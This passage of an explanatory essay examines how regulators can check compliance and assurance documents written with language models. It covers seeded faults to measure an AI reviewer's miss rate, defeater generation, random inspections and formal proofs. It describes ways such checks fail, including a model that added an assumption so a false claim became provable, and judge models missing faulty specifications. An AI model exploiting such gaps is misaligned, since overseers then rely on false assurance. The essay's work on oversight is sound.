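"Origin" can also mean whether a person or a model built the argument. Ikhwantri and Marijan trained software to distinguish the two using the text and the links between claims. Their best versions misclassified only two of 72 assurance cases, but GPT-4o had written 61 of the 72, so always answering "machine" would have been right 85% of the time. The software may also have partly learned to recognise format, because 39 of the 46 human-written cases in the whole collection came from a drone project that used a different format from all the machine-written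 ones.

Ikhwantri and Marijan suggest using the result to choose cases for closer human inspection, not to judge whether an argument is valid. That is sensible, but it would do little to narrow the selection for a regulator who expects nearly every applicant to use a model.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

Reviewers use a checklist to confirm that the expected things are present, while an adversarial reviewer looks for defeaters, the reasons or evidence that would undermine a claim. For the claim that the payroll company tested its backups every quarter, one defeater is "unless the backup software has changed since the test", which the reviewer would check by going back to the file. Another is "unless server R2 was not running on the day", for which the reviewer would request the server's records.

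In the 2024 CoDefeater study, Gohar and Lutz compared GPT-3.5's suggestions with 123 defeaters that people had written for a protection system at the Large Hadron Collider and a drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of them and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five sensible defeaters for the drone that the experts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging obstacles such as birds, which attack drones quite often.

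In a later study, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), reviewers assessed the quality of 171 objections, called defeaters, that a model had generated for the same collider system and for a car's adaptive cruise control. A useful defeater had to explain what was wrong, where in the argument, and why it mattered. About 52% gave concrete information on all three, and only about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent.

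Eight practitioners then used the tool while developing assurance cases and adopted about 32% of its suggestions. About 23% of the defeaters were found only by people and about 30% only by the model, so neither could replace the other. The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first attempt. Working in that order may also address Graydon and Lehman's worry that engineers who start with a model's answer think less for themselves.

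The 52% is less reliable than it looks, because two reviewers often disagreed on the ratings, as Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) found when they reanalysed them in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*. The reviewers gave the same rating to only 42 of the 75 cruise-control objections when judging why each one mattered. Their kappa on that question was −0.02, slightly worse than chance, and the highest kappa for any part of the assessment was 0.44. The kappas may be low partly because the ratings were bunched together, but matching on only 42 of 75 is still poor agreement.

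Viger argues that a model's mistakes are safer when it looks for defeaters than when it writes the argument, because an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That holds as long as people decide which objections to dismiss. If another model answers the objections, its mistakes can create false confidence again. A company could then submit 50 objections with 50 fluent answers and look diligent, even if the list left out the question about server R2.

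### Measuring the reviewer with planted faults

Neither kind of reading tells a regulator how much its reviewer misses. One way to find out is to use seeded faults, which are known defects that someone plants in documents before the reviewer reads them. If the reviewer finds 30 of 40, its catch rate is 75%. With only 40 faults, luck matters a lot, so the regulator also needs a range. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

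(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of faults, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 40, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. If the reviewer found 300 of 400, the range would narrow to between 71% and 79%.

The catch rate also helps estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose the reviewer finds 12 real faults in the same documents. If it catches 75% of all faults, there were about 16, so about four remain. Using the ends of the catch rate's range gives between two and eight remaining faults.

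This estimate assumes the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, which is the method's main weakness. The easiest way to plant 40 faults is to have a model write them, but a similar reviewer model may find those more easily than the faults engineers make. The reviewer may also do far worse on faults left by a similar author model, as the joint miss calculation showed. Real faults from past inspections are a better source because someone has already missed them. Some of the planted faults should also be omissions, such as a missing validation step.

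A reviewer's catch rate needs to be measured separately for each kind of fault. The AI reviewer at AAAI-26 was much better at finding planted technical errors than errors about a paper's significance, and a single average would have hidden this. Measuring separate rates takes a bigger test, though. If a reviewer finds eight of ten faults of one kind, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be much use.

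The test also needs clean documents, because a reviewer that flags every paragraph will find every planted fault. It should include some false records that read well, like the August entry. A reviewer that sees only text will miss nearly all of them. Repeating the test with a reviewer that can check the server's records would show how much that access helps.

PolicyGuard includes a small version of this test. For each rule, Malik and colleagues rewrote a compliant passage so that it broke the rule, checked the result by hand, and ran it through the software. If the software missed the violation, a model repaired the rule or its questions. One planted fault per rule can show that the rule works at least once, but not how often it works in practice. The 81% catch rate on the five real contracts is much better evidence of that.

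### Going to the system

Server R2 probably kept its own record of when it was running, and its hosting provider may have another. An auditor with direct access to either could expose the false August entry in minutes. A model could do this too if the company gave it permission to query the records, and it could check every entry instead of a sample. A determined company could edit its own server's records, so a copy held by someone else is better evidence.

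The auditor could also ask the company to restore a backup on the spot, which shouldn't be a large burden, since the restore in May took less than three hours. This would show whether the backups work now, which customers care about more than whether someone tested them in August. But it wouldn't show whether the company kept its promise in the third quarter, so an auditor who wants to know both also needs the records.

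Inspectors can't visit every firm, but they have to choose some at random, because visiting only the firms that a reviewer model flags would never reveal what the model misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, 875 had convincing files after language models arrived, and 400 of those firms didn't comply. If inspectors visited 50 of the 875 at random, they would find about 23 that didn't comply, and the regulator could estimate that between 33% and 60% of the convincing files were misleading. Before language models, 50 random visits to firms with convincing files would have found about nine that didn't comply, for a range of 10% to 31%. Fifty visits would therefore be enough to show the regulator that a convincing file had lost most of its value as evidence of compliance.

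Software companies already do something like this with faults that models report. Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in open-source software, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it reported as high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, then assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real, but that only 62.4% were high or critical. These checks measure false alarms and exaggerated severity, but they can't show how many flaws the model missed because they covered only flaws it had reported.

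Models can also help auditors examine a system much more closely than before. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to audit the Miden VM, software that lets someone prove they ran a program correctly without revealing its inputs. AI agents spent six months building tools for the audit. The work took so long partly because Miden had its own programming language and almost no existing tools. Among other things, the new tools found a missing check that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal customers' money. Because the auditors were testing the product itself, a better description of it couldn't have hidden the flaw.

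Some problems can be found only by visiting the site. The FDA's investigators didn't need special tools to see the insects at Purolea's factory, but a model reviewing the company's procedures would not have detected them.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

For a few claims, a mathematical proof can replace both reading and inspection. If a company claims that a program can never crash on certain inputs, it can write the claim in a formal language and have a model look for a proof. A small program called a proof checker then tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model must try again. In ordinary review, by contrast, a fluent mistake may persuade the reviewer.

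Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use), in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every input up to a set size, not just the ones a fuzz test tries.

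*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Nobody could read them all or needs to. It also reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat. Those bugs were worth finding whatever one thinks of the proofs.

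The guarantee is narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. The proofs cover only 239 specific ways into the libraries' code, and only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip, while most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a complete x86 program, so this gap may not last.

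The proofs also don't cover logic bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The payroll company's backup program could silently skip the document store every night and still satisfy a proof that it never crashes.

A stronger proof would need a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do, and the checker can't verify that this statement is right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain the problem in *The proof is in the spec*, written for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of work. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially a textbook description of the general method. The description passed every check but had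 little to do with Etcd, making it the formal equivalent of empty assurance text. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the actual code.

A specification can also make a false claim provable. In another of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, a model had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Having another model check the specification helps only partly. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, model judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

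Anthropic avoided part of this problem by working on the compiled code that the chip runs, so Claude didn't have to paraphrase the program first. Google DeepMind did the same for the messaging app Signal in November 2026. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines describe the chip and the security properties, and people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on 0.4% of the text, which is still a lot of difficult reading but a far better use of an expert's time than looking for a wrong number in a long safety analysis.

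Most compliance claims can't be treated this way. A company might prove that its backup program copies every file, but no proof can establish that Okafor restored a database on 13 August.

### Who answers for the document?

The August entry contains a lie even though it has two names on it, a tester's and a checker's, which may belong to people who never saw the entry. Requiring a person to sign is therefore not enough, although regulators rely on it heavily. The FDA, for example, told Purolea to have an authorised person review whatever its AI agents produce.

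Critics object that sign-off becomes a formality when there is too much to read. Everstar's tool, for example, wrote 208 pages in a day. At three minutes a page, reading them would take more than ten hours, before checking any sources. A company that produces a file that long every day will need several full-time readers, or its reviewers will sign documents they haven't read.

Compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that check it (Hodge, 2026, *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*). This suggests that checking is worthwhile, but it is only a correlation, and teams that skip these checks are probably careless about other things as well.

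Studies of experts at work also show that people don't simply approve what a model gives them. Viger's eight practitioners rejected about two-thirds of the suggested defeaters, and the security firms often disagreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings. But these experts were judging short, separate findings, and their only task was to sort good from bad. Someone who signs a finished 90-page file at the end of the week is in a very different position. Agreement between reviewers in the defeater study was also low, which suggests that two qualified people may sign off on different things.

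The objection is therefore strongest against signatures on whole documents, and companies can partly address it by asking people to sign for less. The checker could confirm one fact, such as "I opened the server's own record for this restore", and give the record's number, instead of approving the whole backup file. This check takes a few minutes, and an auditor can repeat it. A company could also plant faults in the documents that its signers read, just as it would for a reviewer model. If a signer approves 30 of 40 faulty files, the company knows that the signature is very weak evidence that a file is sound.

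A signature still has some value when nobody reads the document carefully, because it identifies who will be in trouble if the document is false. That value depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company saves $100,000 a year by not testing its backups, and any inspection would reveal this. If inspectors visit a random 5% of companies each year, the penalty has to exceed $2 million before cheating stops paying. Doubling the number of visits would halve that figure. A regulator that cuts inspections to pay for better document review therefore also makes its penalties less of a deterrent.

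Independent auditors add a second person with something to lose, but the company usually chooses and pays them. If the Delve allegations are right, auditors signed hundreds of reports with the same wording. The AICPA's advice to compare several of a firm's audits partly addresses this, because it tests whether the auditor did separate work. For the payroll company, the auditor's working papers should contain something the company didn't supply, such as the hosting company's record of when server R2 was running. If they contain only a copy of the restoration log, the auditor has signed off on the August restore using the same evidence as everyone else.
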